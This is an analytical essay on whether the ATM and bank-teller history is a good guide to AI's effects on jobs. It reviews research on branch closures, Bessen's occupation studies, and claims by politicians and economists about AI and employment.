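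Phones may have had a larger effect than home computers because a phone with a camera could deposit a paper cheque. Someone banking on a home computer could pay bills but typically still had to take cheques to a branch or an ATM. Brookings credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping to make phone deposits possible. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an opinion column, describes another federal law, which gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones in 2000. Teller numbers rose for several years after both laws, so neither was enough to start the decline, though mobile banking might have spread more slowly without them.

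Small businesses gave banks another reason to keep branches. Anenberg and colleagues found that in urban markets, lenders with no local branch made less than 20 per cent of the small business loans they studied, though that share had risen substantially since 2011. Self-employed households were about 6 percentage points more likely to visit a branch than households that worked for someone else.

### Mergers and the value of deposits

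Mergers cannot easily explain why the number of branches began to fall around 2010, because banks had been merging for decades while the number grew. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) examined openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 and found that a bank was much more likely to close a recently acquired branch if it already had another in the same zip code. Mergers therefore help predict which branches closed. But earlier mergers had mainly extended large banks into new areas, and at that time openings outnumbered closings by two or three to one.

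Narayanan and colleagues instead emphasize the value of local deposits. A bank profits when it pays depositors less than the market rate of interest, and it earns more from customers who do not move their money when rates rise. The authors measure this with β, the share of a rise in market rates that a bank passes on to depositors. They assume that deposits run off evenly over ten years and that the long-term interest rate is 2.5 per cent. Leaving aside operating costs, the value to the bank of each dollar deposited is then:

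(1 − β) × (1 − 1/1.025^10)

A deposit of $100 is worth about $17.50 to the bank when β is 0.2 and about $15.30 when β is 0.3. The paper predicts β for each branch from the age, income, education and shareholdings of people living nearby, then compares branches of the same bank in the same year.

Large banks tended to close the branches with less valuable deposits. When deposit value was lower by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the chance of closure was about 0.4 percentage points a year higher, compared with an average of 4 per cent. After the pandemic began, the difference exceeded one percentage point. Growth in local lending was a poor predictor of closures.

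The paper attributes these differences to technology. Educated people who own shares are more likely to bank online or by phone, so they can move money to a better rate more easily and have less need for a nearby branch. This supports Oks's claim that closures were concentrated where people took up digital banking. But the paper does not directly measure who used an app in each area, and its argument covers internet banking as well as phones. Branches with less valuable deposits were also more likely to close between 2001 and 2007, before smartphones could have had much effect, although the relationship was weaker then.

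The study is better at explaining which branches closed than why the total fell. Comparing branches of the same bank in the same year removes the effects of anything that affected all of that bank's branches, including the release of its app and the very low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis. When market rates are close to zero, a bank gains little by paying depositors less than the market rate, so its branches are worth less even if no customer changes how they bank. Narayanan and colleagues cite other research that gives this as a reason banks closed branches.

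Areas with less valuable deposits also attracted more new branches, since newcomers can more easily win customers who respond to interest rates. Because low deposit value went with both more openings and more closings, it cannot by itself explain the net loss of branches. Part of that loss came from banks opening fewer branches. A large bank's annual chance of opening a branch in any zip code it might have entered fell from about 0.8 per cent before the financial crisis to about 0.2 per cent afterwards.

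The pandemic accelerated a decline that was already ten years old. Large banks closed nearly 8 per cent of their branches between June 2020 and June 2021. Mobile phone location data show that branch visits fell by 31 per cent at large banks and 15 per cent at small banks between 2019 and 2021. The drop was steeper in areas with more educated, share-owning residents, which fits the view that many customers learned to manage without a branch during lockdowns. Banks then closed a larger share of their branches in the areas where visits had fallen most.

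## Applying the example to AI

People who bring up ATMs in debates about AI usually mean to reassure. Oks writes that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, cited them in 2017 to explain why he was a "denier" about technological job loss. Lewis credits him with the whole argument about cheaper branches. On 3 May 2017 Schmidt told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that technology would dislocate many workers but that "in aggregate, there will be more jobs", according to MIT News' *Eric Schmidt visits MIT to discuss computing, artificial intelligence, and the future*, though the remarks quoted there do not mention ATMs. By 2017 the number of full-time tellers had been falling for about six years.

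### What Vance and Moore claimed

Vice President Vance has used the example at least three times. In a speech on 18 March 2025, he said there were "more people today working in customer service in the financial sector" than when the ATM arrived (*Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, 2025). He made a narrower claim two months later, in an interview in Rome (Catholic News Agency, 2025) with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence, Vance replied that "we have more bank tellers today" than when the ATM was created. He repeated the claim about tellers at an event in North Dakota, according to Gigafact's *Vance and Senator John Hoeven Discuss Major Legislative Victory in North Dakota*.

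The claim about tellers is probably false, though not by much, since the household survey implies somewhat fewer tellers today than in 1972. By the same rough comparison, it would still have been true in 2018, before the pandemic losses. The March version covers many more occupations, so counts of tellers cannot show whether it is true. Vance also told Douthat that tellers have "pretty good wages relative to other folks", but their median pay in May 2025 was 16 per cent below the median for all workers.

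Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* replied that teller jobs had fallen by about 50 per cent since their peak in 2007. Both government surveys now show a loss nearer 45 per cent. The newsletter concluded that the early forecasts were wrong mostly about timing. That is generous to the forecasters, who expected ATMs to cause the losses, but it is fair to conclude that a few good decades don't prove an occupation is safe.

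Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, avoids Vance's mistake by accepting, in his August 2026 column for Creators, that teller jobs have declined. He blames the smartphone and Apple Pay. He still presents the ATM as the better guide to AI, but doesn't explain why AI should resemble the ATM more than the smartphone. Moore also says, without offering evidence, that banks responded to ATMs by pressing for looser branching laws. If so, ATMs would be an indirect cause of some of the branches usually credited to deregulation.

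### Tasks, jobs and demand

A stronger version of the argument rests on the difference between a task and a job, and does not require teller numbers to have risen. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, draws on *Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. They describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone must perform together, so that AI can take over one task without eliminating the job.

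When the argument is applied to AI, radiologists take the place of bank tellers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton was largely right about the technology. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and they can flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Besides finding abnormalities, a radiologist checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, explains the results and signs the report.

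The radiology example is good evidence that a machine can do a job's central task well without eliminating the job. It is weaker evidence that AI increased the demand for radiologists, since Chicago Booth Review attributes the shortage partly to an ageing population. It is similarly hard to attribute the growth in bank branches to ATMs, because population and income were also rising as ATMs spread.

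The other half of the argument concerns demand. In a talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Autor separates two principles. Under the O-ring principle, people's remaining tasks gain value as machines do the rest reliably, and this determines what kind of work people do. The number of jobs depends on what he calls the "never-get-enough" principle, that people keep finding more things to want as they grow richer. The second principle applies to the economy as a whole. If AI makes legal advice cheap, clients might buy much more of it or spend the savings on holidays. Total employment could hold up in either case, but lawyers benefit only if clients buy more legal advice.

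### Evidence from other occupations

Bessen's case that tellers are typical rests mainly on his study of 317 US occupations, which linked computer use to about 0.9 per cent faster job growth a year, offset by losses in other occupations. Surveys in 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997 measured computer use by asking people whether they used a computer directly at work. The gain was just under half a per cent a year in the simplest comparison, and nearly doubled once Bessen allowed for the kinds of work that employers could move abroad. The association also held among mid-wage occupations and highly routine ones, where many economists expected computers to do the most harm.

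The offsetting losses fell unevenly. The net effect on employment was negative in low-wage occupations, where only 14 per cent of workers used computers, and positive in high-wage occupations, where 69 per cent did. Bessen gives the example of a manager who starts typing letters on a word processor, which leaves less work for typists.

Bessen's formula helps interpret the near-zero total. Suppose every occupation in an industry becomes 1 per cent more productive at once. No occupation gets cheaper relative to the others, so the substitution terms cancel and employment changes by ε − 1 per cent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. A net effect close to zero therefore implies an average elasticity close to 1, the borderline between gaining and losing jobs. The estimate is imprecise, and the larger net effect in the 2016 revision would imply a somewhat higher elasticity. But these results do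 not show that demand usually grows enough for automation to create many jobs.

Much of the growth in occupations that used computers came at the expense of people who did not use them. AI is different because so many occupations are adopting it at the same time. If lawyers, paralegals and legal secretaries all become more productive together, they can take less work from one another, and employment depends more on how much extra legal work clients buy.

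The regressions also don't cover the kind of automation in the teller story. They measure computers that workers use, whereas customers operate ATMs. Bessen writes that digital technology may transfer work to households, but excludes that possibility from the analysis. Mobile banking is one such transfer, because the customer photographs the cheque and no teller handles it.

### Choosing examples by their outcome

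Some precedents for AI are less encouraging than the bank teller. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen himself mentions typographers and switchboard operators, whose numbers fell, but he replies that related occupations grew, such as graphic designers and receptionists. This is a reasonable argument that automation need not reduce total employment. It does not support the claim that automation tends to preserve the occupation it affects, and Bessen says that the new jobs required different skills.

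Tellers became a famous example because their numbers had held up, so they may not be representative. Bessen's other examples, such as cashiers and paralegals, had also grown. His regressions are less affected by this selection problem because they include occupations that shrank as well as those that grew. He dropped 24 occupations that were missing from the data in some years, but they made up less than 3 per cent of the sample.

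One way to rescue the argument is to identify in advance which occupations are at risk. Adam Schickling, chief economist at the investment firm Vanguard, attempts this in *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), a commentary for Fortune. He argues that automating isolated tasks rarely causes large job losses except in occupations consisting of a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operation. The rule is sensible but hard to apply beforehand. In 1970, a teller who spent the day taking cheques and handing out cash might well have seemed to have a narrow job.

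### Whether demand will grow enough

The most basic objection is that AI may make a service much cheaper without bringing in many more customers. Demand for cloth eventually reached that point, and demand for some kinds of office work may already be close to it. Optimists can reply that nobody knew in 1810 how much cloth people would want, and that markets for software, medicine or legal advice may still grow a great deal.

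Automating one step may also lower the price of the product only slightly. Writing code is only part of producing software, and if somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works, faster coding will not speed up the whole process by the same amount. The people who do those other steps become more valuable, but the price falls less, so customers have less reason to buy more.

### Tasks left to people

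Even when demand is strong, an occupation benefits only while its workers have something to contribute. In 2015 Bessen listed some contributions he expected to last. Financial advisers reassure clients when markets fall, salespeople inspire confidence that a firm will deal fairly with unexpected problems, and doctors guide patients through difficult choices. He wrote that computer scientists did not foresee computers acquiring such abilities "anytime soon".

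That list may be too hopeful. Lewis suggests that future machines could give financial planning advice and help with loans, which is similar to the work that was supposed to keep tellers employed after ATMs took over dispensing cash.

One reply concedes part of this argument. A customer may want advice from a person who will still be accountable for it next year, and a hospital may want a radiologist's signature even when the software reads the scan better. The general condition, as Oks says, is that people working with AI produce more than AI would alone. If they do, a person could be worth employing even if an AI system outperformed them at every separate task.

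It is hard to say how long that will remain true, and the answer will differ between occupations. Vance told Douthat that truck drivers might get more sleep and concentrate on the last mile of a delivery. Slow Boring answered that driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, so the last mile presents no particular technical obstacle. Neither the teller story nor Bessen's formula can settle such disputes, because ATMs never went beyond routine transactions and the formula applies only while some human work remains. In 2015 Bessen thought one would be "hard pressed" to find a case where computers had automated all of the work.

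### Speed and retraining

Tellers had a long time to adjust, because ATMs were still spreading rapidly thirty years after the first one was installed. A teller who disliked selling could retire or find other work before the job changed completely. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

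Bessen acknowledges that adjustment is difficult. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen argued that the main problem with computers was a shortage of new skills. Graphic design schools, for example, kept teaching print while employers wanted web and mobile designers. Employers hesitated to train people who might leave, and the median designer's pay stagnated for thirty years. Factory wages also stayed flat for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until training became standardized. According to the later working paper, computer use can account for about 40 per cent of the growth since 1990 in the pay gap between the top tenth of US workers and the median worker. Bessen's remedies include certifying skills that people learn at work, so that other employers will recognize and pay for them.

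These remedies depend on people getting a first job where they can learn, and Amodei's warning is about those jobs. If firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, an occupation can look healthy for years while fewer people learn to do it.

Some economists are less worried. Schickling writes that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with other occupations or outgrown them, and that the slowdown in hiring has been broad. In *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?* (Pizzolato, 2026), the finance professor Tania Babina says there is no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs, although the heads of companies such as Block and Bolt have cited it when announcing layoffs. These statements do not rule out job losses concentrated among young workers, since beginners make up a small part of most occupations. Executives' explanations for layoffs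 are also weak evidence, because attributing layoffs to AI sounds better to investors than attributing them to falling sales.

### Reorganized firms

Oks and Schickling tell almost the same history of banking but draw different lessons from it. Both say that the ATM automated part of a teller's work and that the larger loss of jobs came when mobile banking let customers skip the branch. Schickling reports that 36 per cent of bank customers used branches as their main way of banking in 2007, compared with 9 per cent in 2025. Both also say that firms are now mostly fitting AI into jobs designed for people, and neither expects AI to displace many workers while that continues.

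Oks thinks the main threat to jobs comes from firms built around AI from the start. He doubts that a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that takes over one employee's duties, will change much, because the organization around it still depends on people in many small ways. A fully automated firm would not depend on them. Oks adds that AI, unlike electricity or the steam engine, may eventually be able to design these organizations itself, and he sees no clear reason why people would have to be part of them.

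Schickling places AI in "the ATM phase" and calls fears of widespread job loss "likely overblown". He accepts that a deeper reorganization may come, but expects it to reshape workers' roles and create occupations nobody has yet imagined. He points out that mobile banking created work for cybersecurity analysts and payment engineers.

His evidence about the present does not support such a confident forecast. If AI is in its ATM phase, the banking precedent suggests that something like mobile banking comes next, and close to half of teller jobs disappeared after 2007. The new occupations are a better argument, but few tellers could have become payment engineers. Oks describes the replacement jobs as a few highly skilled ones and many more low-skilled ones, including customer service. His own case also has a gap, because he gives no example of the fully automated firm he describes, and whether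 such firms could win customers and satisfy regulators is so far a guess.
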